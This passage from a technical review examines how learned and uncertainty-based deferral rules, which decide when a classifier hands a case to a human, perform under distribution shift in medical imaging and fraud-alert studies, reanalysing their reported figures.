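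The softmax, SWAG and Bayesian network thresholds improved as they deferred more images, while MC dropout got steadily worse. The thresholds were also hard to set. Most uncertainty scores were close to zero, and lowering a threshold slightly sometimes sent every image to the human. For the Bayesian network, finer control would have required adjusting the threshold in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

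### Results on corrupted photographs

Wundram and Baumgartner found similar deferral behavior at all five levels of corruption and discussed the middle level in detail. They plotted these results as curves but gave no numbers for how much accuracy each method lost.

Blur did less harm than noise, and most methods behaved much as they had on ordinary images. One possible reason is that AIROGS already includes blurred photographs, since blur is a common fault in retinal images, but has fewer images resembling artificial pixel noise. That would fit the idea that deferral rules fail where training data are sparse, but nobody measured how much blur the training images contained.

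Under noise, the two-stage curve fell at every deferral rate. Wundram and Baumgartner concluded that the method consistently deferred images it would have classified correctly instead of those it would have misclassified. The method also still deferred mostly glaucoma images.

With the one-stage method, lowering the deferral cost should increase the deferral rate, but on corrupted images it sometimes reduced it. The method trains a separate network for each cost, and networks that behave alike on familiar images can behave differently on unfamiliar ones. A hospital using such a system could not rely on the cost setting to control how many images reach its doctors.

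SWAG gave the best results on corrupted images and MC dropout the worst. Under noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still behaved as expected, so the other three of the five thresholds also had problems. These results support those two uncertainty scores more than they support thresholds in general.

### Why a falling curve may not mean misrouting

A falling curve indicates misrouting when it plots ordinary accuracy, but it may not when it plots balanced accuracy, especially if the method defers mostly glaucoma images. This caveat applies to the two-stage method's falling curve under noise, which looks like the clearest evidence of misrouting in the study.

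Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 300 of them with glaucoma, and the classifier is as accurate as the two-stage method in the table above. It recognizes 133 of the glaucoma images, misses the other 167, and wrongly labels 184 healthy images as glaucoma. Now suppose the rejector defers all 317 images that the classifier would label as glaucoma.

| | All images | Images kept after deferral |
|---|---|---|
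| Glaucoma images: correct / missed | 133 / 167 | 0 / 167 |
| Healthy images: correct / false alarms | 9,516 / 184 | 9,516 / 0 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 96.5% | 98.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 71% | 50% |

The classifier is wrong on more than half of the deferred images, whereas a random selection of 317 images would have included about 11 errors. But balanced accuracy on the kept images falls by 21 points, because the system defers every glaucoma image that the classifier identified correctly.

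The rule still has a serious fault, because it defers none of the glaucoma cases that the classifier misses. If the human were always right, the whole system's balanced accuracy would be about 72%, practically the same as with random deferral. So compared with random deferral, the rule looks much better by ordinary accuracy, about the same by the system's balanced accuracy, and much worse by the study's measure.

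The real two-stage method may not have followed this rule, and it may have done worse on noisy images. Checking this would require counts of right and wrong classifications among the deferred images, separately for eyes with glaucoma and healthy eyes.

### Other explanations for the results

The two-stage method fits its deferral rule after its classifiers, so joint training cannot explain why its curve falls steadily under noise. That curve therefore does not support the objection that specialization makes a system brittle. The second-stage network received two measures of uncertainty as inputs, so it had the information to defer uncertain images, but something in its training led it to use that information poorly.

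Class imbalance could be part of the reason the learned methods did worse. When Liu and colleagues tested the method, they removed patients from the larger group until the two groups were about the same size. In AIROGS, healthy images outnumber glaucoma images by more than 30 to 1. Wundram and Baumgartner compensated for this during training, but then kept the versions of the learned models with the lowest loss on the validation set. TheyKept the versions of the uncertainty-based models that best separated glaucoma from healthy images when at least 90% of healthy images were cleared. If the validation set had the natural share of glaucoma, healthy images would have dominated the loss, whereas the final measure gave glaucoma images half the weight.

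Similar faults occur in other studies without any shift. Liu and colleagues trained a one-stage system, using a different loss from Mao and colleagues, to detect heart attacks from hospital discharge summaries. As they lowered the weight on deferral, the system's deferral rate and F1 score fluctuated instead of rising steadily. On photographs with real annotators' answers, Montreuil and colleagues found that one earlier loss led the system to defer every image. Its classifier was right at most 11.6% of the time, barely above chance for ten categories. Wundram and Baumgartner found that the deferral rate became more sensitive to the cost settings on corrupted images, so the shift seems to have made an existing weakness worse. But we cannot tell how much worse without numbers for each method's advantage over random deferral before and after the shift.

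Neither learned method was expert-aware, so they could only learn which images were hard for the classifier. Wundram and Baumgartner did not measure human accuracy on either ordinary or corrupted photographs, so the number of missed deferrals is unknown. If noise also confused the doctor, deferring some of the images that the classifier kept and got wrong would not have helped.

### X-rays with parts erased

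A limited search of preprints found one other direct test, in an overlooked part of Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 paper. That test did use a jointly trained, expert-aware system. The search did not cover medical databases, so there may be other tests.

Mozannar and Sontag trained the system to detect five conditions on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large collection. They trained the network for three passes through the data as an ordinary classifier, then for one pass with their joint loss. The simulated expert was always right on X-rays that showed support devices, such as tubes or pacemakers, and right 70% of the time on the rest. They reasoned that a patient with such a device may have a medical history that the doctor knows about.

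To create the shift, they trained on intact X-rays and tested on X-rays with a randomly placed rectangle erased, covering between 10% and 66% of the image. As baselines for the joint system, they used the method based on separate confidence estimates and a threshold on the classifier's own confidence. For each method, they took the best result at any deferral rate, then averaged over the five conditions.

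On intact X-rays, the joint system's best AUC was between 0.016 and 0.043 higher than that of the separate estimates, depending on the condition. Results worsened as the rectangle grew, and the joint system's lead in AUC shrank because the baselines held steadier. Its lead in the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to finding the rare positive cases, stayed constant. The joint system may therefore have lost more AUC than the baselines, but Mozannar and Sontag do not report that it fell behind them.

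They also hid the left side of every X-ray in both training and testing. All the methods did considerably worse, but the gap between them remained. Missing information alone does not seem to remove the joint system's advantage, so its smaller lead in the other test may come from the mismatch between training and test images. This comparison is only suggestive because the two tests hid different parts of the X-rays.

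The erasure test could also miss a large routing failure. As the classifier gets worse, the best deferral rate can rise. Erasing part of the image does not affect this expert, whose accuracy depends only on whether the original X-ray showed a support device. A system can therefore score well at its best deferral rate by sending the expert more cases, even if it chooses cases poorly at the rate a hospital could sustain. The erased rectangle may also cover the device, which is the system's only sign that the expert is certain to be right. The system might then keep a case it should have deferred, but Mozannar and Sontag did not count such cases.

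Several recent experiments resemble this test without combining a jointly trained, expert-aware system with a shift in the images:

- *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* includes a test on small photographs with added noise, using real annotators' answers. The learned system was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 61.5% for a rule that picked an expert at random whenever the classifier's confidence was below 50%. But the system learned from the noisy images as they arrived, so the noise was part of its training.
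- Mou and colleagues trained systems on CIFAR-10 and CheXpert, but they changed the simulated expert's accuracy over time and left the images alone.
- Soen and colleagues report results on "corrupted" datasets, by which they mean wrong labels or too few examples of some categories in the data used to train the classifier or the expert model. They trained the deferral rule on clean data and tested it on clean data.

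## Medical images from new cameras and hospitals

Researchers have also tested deferral on real changes of camera, hospital and patients. Uncertainty-based deferral failed in some of these tests and worked in others. One jointly trained system deferred about half as often at unfamiliar hospitals as on its ordinary test images, although the underlying model was no more accurate there.

### The Chákṣu photographs

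Wundram and Baumgartner tested their seven methods on new-camera photographs from the Chákṣu dataset. Each cell below gives the AIROGS result first and the Chákṣu result second.

| Method | AUC | Balanced accuracy | Healthy images correct | Glaucoma images correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.852 → 0.532 | 73.5% → 50.8% | 97.6% → 97.4% | 49.4% → 4.2% |
| Softmax | 0.810 → 0.411 | 73.5% → 44.4% | 93.8% → 84.6% | 53.2% → 4.2% |
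| SWAG | 0.838 → 0.583 | 76.6% → 46.1% | 84.8% → 21.4% | 70.5% → 70.8% |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.799 → 0.606 | 67.4% → 54.1% | 95.8% → 91.5% | 39.0% → 16.7% |
| MC dropout | 0.827 → 0.575 | 76.6% → 55.2% | 88.5% → 81.2% | 64.6% → 29.2% |
| One-stage learned deferral | 0.836 → 0.567 | 74.6% → 54.8% | 85.0% → 51.3% | 64.3% → 58.3% |
| Two-stage learned deferral | 0.818 → 0.569 | 71.1% → 49.6% | 98.1% → 99.1% | 44.2% → 0% |

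The one-stage method's AUC fell from 0.836 to 0.567, where 0.5 is guessing, and the two-stage method missed every case of glaucoma. The uncertainty methods also got much worse. Even SWAG, which had handled noise best, labeled 79% of healthy images as glaucoma.

Wundram and Baumgartner don't report the number of photographs, but every share in the table is consistent with 24 glaucoma images and 117 healthy ones. With that many images, a classifier that guessed at random would have an AUC between about 0.37 and 0.63 in 95% of tests. All seven methods fall in that range, so the table can't show which of them works best with a new camera.

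The methods also made opposite errors. If those counts are right, the two-stage model labeled only one of the 141 images as glaucoma, while SWAG labeled 109 as glaucoma. Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026), in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, found a similar excess of false alarms. They trained a classifier for nine diagnoses on photographs from two cameras in Bangladesh, then applied it unchanged to 800 photographs from the REFUGE dataset. It still found 95% of the glaucoma cases, but the share of healthy eyes it correctly identified fell from 93% to 41%.

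### Why the Chákṣu results do not show misrouting

The learned models behind the AIROGS figures deferred no AIROGS images, and Wundram and Baumgartner do not say whether any model deferred images from Chákṣu. The figures for all seven methods fit the same 141 images, so the accuracies must include any deferred images. If the learned models kept every Chákṣu image, the cost setting could be the reason. Other models from the same experiment, trained with settings that led them to defer some AIROGS images, might have sent most of the Chákṣu images to a doctor.

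Wundram and Baumgartner skipped the deferral analysis because classification failed, and that failure is a fair objection to using balanced accuracy on the kept images. With 24 glaucoma images, misclassifying one changes balanced accuracy by two points, or by four after a rule has deferred half of them.

But the deferral rate would still have been informative. When the classifier performs at chance and the doctor does better, a useful rejector should defer nearly every case. Measuring the rate requires no diagnoses, and 141 images are enough to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 90%. A model that deferred 10% of images in both AIROGS and Chákṣu would be classifying 90% of the Chákṣu images itself, no better than chance.

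This argument depends on how the system weighs its errors. Labeling every Chákṣu image healthy would be right 83% of the time, so a system that counted all errors equally should keep the images rather than defer them if the doctor were right less often than that. But a system that labeled every image healthy would be useless for glaucoma screening, because it would never find the disease.

### Fixed thresholds at new sites

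Two tests from 2026, both using uncertainty thresholds, report deferral rates after a change of site. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to tell benign from malignant nodules. Their system sends an image to a radiologist if the networks disagree too much, or if the estimated probability of cancer is neither low nor high. They developed it on the TN5000 dataset, then froze every setting and applied it to 614 images from another dataset, TN3K.

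The AUC fell from 0.938 to 0.787, and the share of images going to the radiologist rose from 31.1% to 83.7%. A system should generally defer more when its classifier is weaker, but a clinic would have 2.7 times as many images to review as it had planned for. We also can't tell from the rate alone whether the system was right about the 100 or so images it kept. The scanner may not be the only cause of the change, since 71% of the nodules in TN5000 were malignant, compared with 38% in TN3K, and the researchers cropped the nodules differently in the two sets.

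Sourav and colleagues found that a threshold can also defer too few images when the data shift. They set a confidence threshold to give 95% accuracy on the images their classifier kept, then used the same threshold on two outside collections, JSIEC and RFMiD. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the upper limit on missed deferrals, which would occur if the human reader were perfect.

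| Test images | Coverage | Accuracy on kept images | Kept and wrong, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 88% | 94.7% | 5% |
| JSIEC | 67% | 85.0% | 10% |
| RFMiD | 59% | 66.5% | 20% |

The deferral rate rose from 12% to 41% on RFMiD, but the model was still wrong on one in three of the images it kept. Sourav and colleagues scored models on both outside collections while designing their method, so results could be worse at a completely new site.

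### Referral can fail when classification works

In an older test, Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, on American photographs from EyePACS and tested them on Indian photographs from APTOS. Unlike the classifiers tested on Chákṣu, these networks did well on the new images, but choosing cases by uncertainty worked much less well than it had on the American ones. The two sets differ in equipment, image quality, patients and the share of people with the disease, so this is a broader change than a pure covariate shift.

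The referral rule measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when a network gives the disease a 50% chance, and referred the most uncertain images first. The table shows results for a ResNet-50. The averages cover all referral rates, from none to nearly all of the images.

| Test images | Accuracy without referral | Average accuracy on kept images | AUC without referral | Average AUC on kept images |
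|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS, United States | 89% | 95% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| APTOS, India | 86% | 90% | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Without referral, the AUC was higher on the Indian images than on the American ones. The AUC on the Indian images fell as the rule referred more of them, to 0.91 at a referral rate of 50% and 0.82 at 70%. Srivastava and colleagues report that, across the methods they tested, performance dropped by up to about 50% at referral rates above 70%.

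The accuracy figures are less alarming. On the Indian set, the rule's average accuracy was four points higher than the 86% expected from referring images at random. But it reduced errors less than it had on the American images. It cut the average error rate on kept cases by less than a third, from 14% to 10%, compared with more than half, from 11% to 5%, on the American set.

More elaborate methods did not reliably help. One version adapted a newer network to unlabeled images from both countries before training it on the American diagnoses. Its AUC on the Indian images fell from 0.95 without referral to an average of 0.82 with it. With MC dropout, the ResNet-50's AUC fell from 0.96 to an average of 0.86.

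Srivastava and colleagues traced the problem to healthy Indian eyes that the network confidently labeled as diseased. These false alarms often had low entropy, so the rule left them with the network. The cases of disease that the network missed mostly had high entropy, so the rule referred them early. As referral continued, false alarms made up a growing share of the images the network kept.

A simple change to the rule, called split referral, corrected much of this. It ranks the images that the network labels healthy separately from those it labels diseased, then refers the same fraction of each group. On the Indian photographs, it raised the average AUC of a vision transformer, another kind of image network, from 0.868 to 0.964 and its average accuracy from 91.7% to 94.4%. Split referral does not alter the network, so the original losses must have come from which images were referred. It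 would also keep a rule from deferring mostly one predicted class, which the two-stage method did on AIROGS, but Srivastava and colleagues did not try it on learned deferral.

The other successful method, domain-adversarial training, penalizes a network for learning features that reveal which dataset an image came from. It did even better, with an average AUC of 0.979 and accuracy of 96.0%, but it needs unlabeled images from the new site during training. A hospital could collect these images before using the system, but it would have to retrain the network.

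The researchers repeated the test on chest X-rays, training on CheXpert and testing on ChestX-ray14. Referral curves did not rise steadily for three of the five conditions. Split referral raised average balanced accuracy from 75.4% to 84.4%. Diagnoses in the two datasets were extracted from written reports by different methods, so some apparent errors may reflect a change in labeling.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tests classifiers on cancer detection with images from a different hospital system, and on small photographs with five levels of corruption. It compares each classifier's accuracy at a given coverage with an upper bound, the accuracy that perfect ordering of the cases would give. The gap widened as the shift became more severe. Some widening is expected even if a rule orders cases as well as before, because perfect ordering raises accuracy more when the classifier makes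 more errors. A measure of how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones is therefore a better test of the rule.

### Ovarian scans with doctors' own readings

Konuk, Welch and colleagues used such a measure in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, a study for the 2024 MICCAI conference on medical imaging. Unlike the retinal studies, theirs included answers from real doctors. The data came from 3,652 patients with ovarian tumors at 20 centers in eight countries. About 14 doctors assessed each examination, and laboratory analysis of the tissue gave the correct diagnosis.

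The researchers compared seven ways of training a network and estimating its certainty, including ensembles, SWAG and MC dropout. None used the doctors' answers to learn when to defer. One test used new patients from the same centers, another used two hospitals left out of training, and a third used 15 ultrasound devices left out of training. The supplement, *Assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, gives the full results, which the table summarizes as ranges over the seven methods.

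| Test set | F1 of the model alone | Error-detection AUC | Area under the joint F1 curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar centers | 0.741–0.793 | 0.727–0.798 | 0.388–0.394 |
| Unseen hospitals | 0.717–0.760 | 0.719–0.781 | 0.364–0.380 |
| Unseen devices | 0.747–0.764 | 0.741–0.770 | 0.388–0.392 |

The error-detection AUC is the probability that a random wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. It averaged 0.76 over the seven methods on each of the three test sets. The models were somewhat less accurate at the new hospitals, but their uncertainty scores still distinguished wrong predictions from right ones about as well as on the familiar test set. That set had only 278 patients, so a small drop in the AUC could have gone unnoticed, but a large drop like the one on the Indian retinal images would probably have been visible.

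The last column gives the area under the curve of F1 score against coverage for the model and doctors together, from 50% to 100% coverage. The maximum possible area is 0.5. The area was almost unchanged for new devices and a few percent smaller for new hospitals.

On every test set, the joint systems did better than either the doctors or the models alone when set to the right coverage. For images from new devices, some improved F1 by about 4% over both while using only a quarter of the doctors' time. But on unfamiliar data, the joint systems generally needed more help from doctors, and the models lost the advantage over doctors that they had at the familiar centers.

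These are best-case results, because Konuk and colleagues used the test results to choose the best coverage and, for each model, reported whichever certainty measure gave the lowest joint error. A hospital has to set its threshold in advance, and they warn that one chosen on familiar data may not work at a new site. Their uncertainty scores could still rank cases after the data shifted, but the best threshold changed.

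Doctors also made more errors on the cases where the model was uncertain. Past a certain point, sending them more cases made the joint system worse, so more deferral is not always better, even under shift.

### A jointly trained system at new hospitals

Unlike these tests of uncertainty, *DeferredSeg* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a rejector trained on human answers, at hospitals absent from training. The system outlines organs in medical scans and decides for each pixel whether to use its own answer or an expert's. It learns the outlining and the routing together, with a loss adapted from the Mozannar–Sontag method.

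The test used MRI scans of the prostate from four centers with different scanners and imaging protocols. The researchers trained on three centers and tested on the fourth, repeating this for each center. They measured the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines with the Dice score, which is 100% for a perfect match. They simulated the expert by adding errors to the correct outline. The simulated expert was right on 92% of pixels inside the prostate and 98% of those on the boundary or outside.

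Tian and colleagues conclude that deferral makes outlining more robust because their system beat the ordinary model at every center. They do not compare these results with their results on the usual test split, and that comparison is less favorable.

| Test | Ordinary model, Dice | System with one expert, Dice | Gain from deferral | Pixels deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual split | 86.2% | 97.1% | 10.9 points | 4.3% |
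| Center A left out | 86.1% | 87.2% | 1.1 points | 2.5% |
| Center B left out | 81.4% | 84.2% | 2.8 points | 2.2% |
| Center C left out | 84.8% | 86.1% | 1.3 points | 2.0% |
| Center D left out | 86.3% | 88.8% | 2.5 points | 1.7% |

The ordinary model lost less than two points on average at the new centers, but the gain from deferral shrank from 10.9 points to about 1.8. The system also deferred only about half as many pixels. The expert remained highly accurate in every region, so unless its errors coincided with the model's, the system should have deferred most of the pixels it kept and got wrong.

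The usual split used different test patients and may have allowed more training data. But less training data is unlikely to explain most of the change, because leaving out center D removed only 5 of 50 patients, yet the system deferred fewer pixels there than at any other center. With only 5 test patients, that result is uncertain on its own, but the other three centers, with 15 patients each, show the same pattern.

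A version with three simulated experts held up much better. Its Dice score averaged 92.5% across the patients at the new centers, down from roughly 96.6% on the usual split but about eight points above the ordinary model. It deferred fewer pixels than on the usual split, 5.7% instead of 10.3%, but still far more than the one-expert version. When there are several experts, Tian and colleagues add a training penalty to discourage the system from leaving any of them idle, and this penalty may also have kept it from deferring too little.

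### Is the weakness specific to learned deferral?

The one-expert result is the closest match so far to the failure that critics of learned deferral predict. The system was jointly trained and expert-aware, the shift was real, and the model kept work that the expert would have done better. It also deferred less after the shift, whereas the two fixed thresholds deferred more at new sites. But the tasks are too different to conclude much from this contrast, partly because one involves decisions about pixels and the other decisions about patients.

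Uncertainty-based deferral can also fail. On the Indian retinal photographs, a rule that had not learned from a human still did not defer cases that the network confidently got wrong. The ovarian scans show that this does not always happen, even at new hospitals. Whether a network makes its errors confidently at a new site may matter more than whether its deferral rule was learned.

Tian and colleagues also tested PatchCorr, which uses the model's uncertainty to choose small patches of the scan for the expert to correct. On the usual split, with the same share of the image going to the same expert, PatchCorr reached a Dice score of 92.2%, six points above the ordinary model. They did not report its results for the centers left out of training, so a direct comparison with learned routing under shift is missing. If PatchCorr had kept most of its gain there, the problem would probably be learned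 routing. If its gain had shrunk as much as the one-expert system's, the problem would probably be how networks assess unfamiliar scans.

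## Fraud alerts and other tabular decisions under shift

Pearson and colleagues compared a learned deferral rule with an uncertainty-based rule in fraud detection, using the same shifted cases, experts and number of deferrals for both. This comparison is missing for the prostate scans. The figures below come from the 2024 master's thesis behind the study, and the published ones may differ. Learned deferral did better when the shift was mild and humans could take many cases, but it lost this advantage when the shift was severe. In most settings, two methods that allow for unfamiliar cases did better than either rule.

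### The alerts and the simulated analysts

The dataset contains a million synthetic bank account applications, generated to resemble a real fraud dataset. They cover eight months, and about 1% are fraudulent. A separate alert model, trained on the first three months, flagged about 29,000 applications from months 4 to 8, of which 12% were fraudulent. The researchers used only these alerts for the deferral systems, training on months 4 to 6, validating on month 7 and testing on month 8.

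Approving a fraudulent application costs 1 and rejecting a legitimate one costs 0.056, so one missed fraud is as bad as about 18 false alarms. The researchers derived the 0.056 from the alert model, which flags an application when its estimated probability of fraud is at least t = 0.0526. At that threshold, approving and rejecting have equal expected costs if a false alarm costs t/(1 − t), or 0.056. They report the average cost per 100 alerts.

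The alert model worked almost as well in later months as in month 4, which suggested little natural drift. The researchers therefore created a shift by adding noise to 20% of the test alerts, in five settings.

| Setting | Noise added to numerical features, in standard deviations | Chance of switching each categorical or yes-or-no feature |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 1.5 | none |
| Categorical | none | 40% |
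| Low | 1.0 | 30% |
| Medium | 1.5 | 40% |
| High | 2.0 | 50% |

The noise changed the relation between features and fraud because the labels stayed the same, so it is not a pure covariate shift. It also differs from a change in fraudsters' tactics, because fraudsters alter particular features deliberately.

The analysts were simulated, because few datasets include human decisions. *FiFAR* (2023), an earlier fraud dataset for learning to defer, has 50 simulated analysts for the same reason. Pearson and colleagues drew teams of one to five from a pool of 15. Each simulated analyst starts from the correct label and gets it wrong with a probability that depends on the application:

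P(reject | legitimate) = σ(b₀ − k·s) and P(approve | fraudulent) = σ(b₁ + k·s).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and s is a weighted sum of the application's features and the alert model's score. The weights differ between analysts, so the analysts make mistakes on different applications. The constants b₀ and b₁ set the basic error rates, and k controls how much the features matter. The researchers set each analyst's average cost close to the classifier's cost on its training data, about 4 per 100 alerts.

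In each scenario, the analysts had to take a fixed share of the alerts, from 10% to 50%, divided equally among them. The training data included each analyst's answers for 100%, 20%, 5% or 2.5% of the alerts. Combining these four amounts of human data with five kinds of noise, five team sizes and five deferral rates gives 500 scenarios.

### Five ways to assign an alert

Random deferral again serves as the baseline.

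Rejection learning in this study uses an uncertainty threshold, with uncertainty measured by how unusual an alert is. A neural network turns each alert into 50 numbers, and a density estimate measures how common such numbers were among the training alerts. The most unusual alerts go to the analysts until their slots are full.

As in the design of Alves and colleagues, the learning-to-defer system has a classifier that estimates the probability of fraud and a separate model of each analyst's probability of being right. An optimizer then assigns every alert in a batch to the classifier or to one analyst, maximizing the sum of these estimated probabilities while giving each analyst exactly the agreed number of alerts. The system's one-vs-all loss allows all the models to be fitted separately. The system is expert-aware but not jointly trained, so specialization can't explain its failures.

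Density-softmax keeps this system but makes the models less confident about unfamiliar alerts. A second kind of density model, called a normalizing flow, gives each alert a familiarity score d between 0 and 1. If g is the classifier's raw score for fraud, the adjusted probability is

1/(1 + exp(−d·g)).

When g is 3, the classifier gives a 95% probability of fraud. This drops to 57% if d is 0.1, and to 50% if d is 0, whatever the value of g. An analyst's estimated accuracy instead moves closer to their average accuracy on past alerts as the alert becomes less familiar. For a completely unfamiliar alert, the optimizer might therefore compare a classifier at 50% with an analyst at 80%.

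The conformal filter instead decides which alerts the learned system may handle at all. It estimates one density for fraudulent alerts and another for legitimate ones. The month-7 alerts provide a cut-off q_y for each class y, below which only a small share α of that class falls. The filter then lists the labels that are plausible for a new alert x:

C(x) = { y : density of x among alerts of class y ≥ q_y }.

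If the list is empty, the alert looks like neither past fraud nor past legitimate applications, so it goes straight to a human, preferably the one with the best record. All other alerts go through learning to defer. The optimizer chooses α and the assignments together for each batch. It gives less weight to borderline alerts if the batch contains more unfamiliar alerts than expected. The method thus adapts to the shifted alerts, but not to their labels.

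### Costs at 40% deferral

The table shows the cost per 100 alerts when the system defers 40% of alerts to five analysts and learns from each analyst's answers for one fifth of the training alerts. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five runs.

| Noise | Random deferral | Rejection learning | Learning to defer | Density-softmax | Conformal filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 5.25 ± 0.06 | 5.36 ± 0.32 | 5.07 ± 0.46 | 4.93 ± 0.39 | 5.06 ± 0.28 |
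| Categorical | 5.31 ± 0.23 | 5.23 ± 0.10 | 5.07 ± 0.21 | 4.80 ± 0.07 | 4.81 ± 0.13 |
| Low | 5.70 ± 0.19 | 5.39 ± 0.22 | 5.55 ± 0.27 | 5.17 ± 0.10 | 5.18 ± 0.13 |
| Medium | 6.04 ± 0.18 | 5.71 ± 0.22 | 5.84 ± 0.15 | 5.41 ± 0.17 | 5.25 ± 0.14 |
| High | 6.08 ± 0.07 | 5.75 ± 0.12 | 5.89 ± 0.18 | 5.48 ± 0.09 | 4.83 ± 0.21 |

The clearest result is the conformal filter's cost under high noise, which is 1.06 below that of learning to defer and far outside both intervals. The order of learning to defer and rejection learning is much less certain, because their intervals overlap in every row. The thesis's appendix also gives different results for the table's setting of low noise, five analysts, 40% deferral and one fifth of the answers, with 5.26 for learning to defer and 5.42 for rejection learning. This reverses their order in the table, so differences of one or two tenths in a single setting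 mean little.

Learning to defer beat random deferral by 0.15 to 0.24 in every row, and the gap did not shrink as the noise increased, so by this measure its routing did not get worse. But a good rule should have gained much more from deferral under high noise, because the classifier had become much weaker. The classifier's AUC was 0.68 on the unaltered alerts, 0.59 under low noise, 0.52 under medium noise and 0.50, no better than guessing, under high noise. The conformal filter's advantage over random deferral did grow with the noise, from 0.52 to 0.79 to 1.25.

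Learning to defer therefore probably left many noisy alerts with a classifier whose predictions were no better than guesses, because the classifier was often confident about them. The classifier's calibration error was 5.6% on unaltered alerts and 36.2% on alerts with high noise. The noisy alerts left with the classifier look like missed deferrals, but Pearson and colleagues report costs, not the number of misrouted alerts. They could have counted these exactly, because a simulated analyst can answer every alert.

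Every row in the table includes noise, so the table shows how the learned system compared with other rules under shift, but not how much accuracy or skill that system lost when the shift began.

Rejecting every alert would be a useful baseline for these costs, but the researchers did not include it. If 12% of the month-8 alerts were fraudulent, as in the alerts overall, this policy would cost 88 × 0.056, or about 4.9 per 100 alerts. That is lower than the cost of learning to defer in every row, and only two or three results in the table are lower still. The policy also needs no analysts or second classifier, and feature noise can't affect it. The comparison between routing rules still holds, but at this deferral rate most of the systems would have done worse than trusting the alert model.

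The density-softmax results also bear on whether calibration or extrapolation causes bad routing. Under medium noise at 40% deferral, density-softmax had a slightly higher calibration error than learning to defer (4.75% against 4.16%) but a lower cost (5.41 against 5.84), so better average calibration does not explain its better routing. The familiarity score changed the classifier's AUC by at most 0.01, but it restored the models of the analysts to the AUC they had without noise. The gain may therefore have come largely from better estimates of the humans.

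### How the result depends on the deferral rate

Pearson and colleagues report that whether learning to defer or rejection learning cost less depended on the scenario. Learning to defer cost less about 94% of the time in the 72 appendix settings with numerical, categorical or low noise and a deferral rate of 40% or 50%. Under medium and high noise, rejection learning cost less about 78% of the time, at any deferral rate.

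The two percentages cover different deferral rates, so they overstate the effect of noise. The costs printed in the appendix allow a closer comparison.

| Noise | Deferral rate | Settings | Learning to defer cheaper | Rejection learning cheaper | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical, categorical or low | 40–50% | 72 | 67 | 4 | 1 |
| Medium or high | 40–50% | 48 | 23 | 24 | 1 |
| Medium or high | 20–30% | 48 | 0 | 48 | 0 |

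At the same deferral rates, learning to defer went from winning nearly always to winning about half the time when the noise became severe. It lost consistently only when the analysts could review fewer cases. By this count, rejection learning won 72 of the 96 noisier settings (75%), slightly fewer than reported. Even under milder noise, learning to defer won only 15 of 36 settings at a 20% deferral rate.

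A plausible reason is that 20% of the alerts were noisy. With 40% or 50% deferral, the analysts can take many noisy alerts as well as familiar ones on which they beat the classifier, and learning to defer is good at finding those familiar alerts. With 20% deferral, it may be best to send the analysts almost only noisy alerts. Rejection learning finds noisy alerts well when the noise is strong, but it gains little from deferring more alerts after that. Under high noise with five analysts and full human data, its cost stayed at about 5.7 when its deferral rate rose from 20% to 50%.

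Learning to defer also had a higher cost than random deferral in 13 of the 96 settings with medium or high noise, ten of them with a single analyst. The largest gaps, up to 0.69, occurred with one analyst at 50% deferral, but the random baseline is irregular there. The cost of random deferral should change linearly with the deferral rate, since each extra deferred case replaces an average classifier decision with an average human one. With one analyst, high noise and full human data, it was instead 6.23, 6.24, 6.00 and 5.39 at rates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The sudden drop may reflect which analysts the runs happened to draw, so these gaps are weak evidence that learned routing had become worse than chance.

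The results at 20% deferral are harder to dismiss. When the system had every analyst's answer to every training alert, its cost was higher than that of random deferral in 12 of the 15 combinations of noise and team size, though never by more than 0.20. When it had only one fortieth of the answers, it beat random deferral in all 15, so more information about the analysts apparently made the routing worse. With so few answers, a model can learn little about an analyst beyond their average accuracy, so the system mostly defers alerts on which the classifier is unsure. With more answers, it may use its limited deferrals on alerts where an analyst looks exceptionally good, and some of those estimates will be wrong on noisy alerts.

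### How much of the gain comes from the filter

The share of alerts that the conformal filter flagged raises a doubt about the learned baseline. The table uses the appendix results for the setting with five analysts, full human data and 20% deferral.

| Noise | Alerts flagged as unfamiliar | Learning to defer, cost | Conformal filter, cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical | 0.8% | 5.72 | 5.22 | 0.50 |
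| Low | 2.1% | 5.98 | 5.45 | 0.53 |
| Numerical | 7.2% | 5.57 | 5.30 | 0.27 |
| Medium | 7.8% | 6.52 | 5.65 | 0.87 |
| High | 15.6% | 6.37 | 5.25 | 1.12 |

Under categorical noise, the filter sent fewer than one alert in 100 straight to a human. If 12% of those alerts were fraudulent, correcting a wrong decision on every one of them would save about 0.14 per 100 alerts, but the actual saving was 0.50. For low noise, the same calculation gives at most 0.35, and the actual saving was 0.53.

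Since all the other alerts supposedly went through the same learned system as in the baseline, something besides the filter must have lowered the cost. The lower weight on borderline alerts could explain part of the reduction, or the two versions of the learned system may have differed in a way the researchers do not describe. The printed intervals for learning to defer with full human data are also nearly identical across every team size and deferral rate at a given noise setting, which would be unusual for separate runs. The baseline's poor results at 20% deferral therefore need an independent check before anyone attributes them to the shift.

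This doubt does not undermine the result under high noise. There the filter flagged 15.6% of alerts at a 20% deferral rate and about 17% at higher deferral rates, close to the 20% that were noisy. Most of the flagged alerts were noisy. Correct decisions on that many alerts could easily produce a saving of 1.12.

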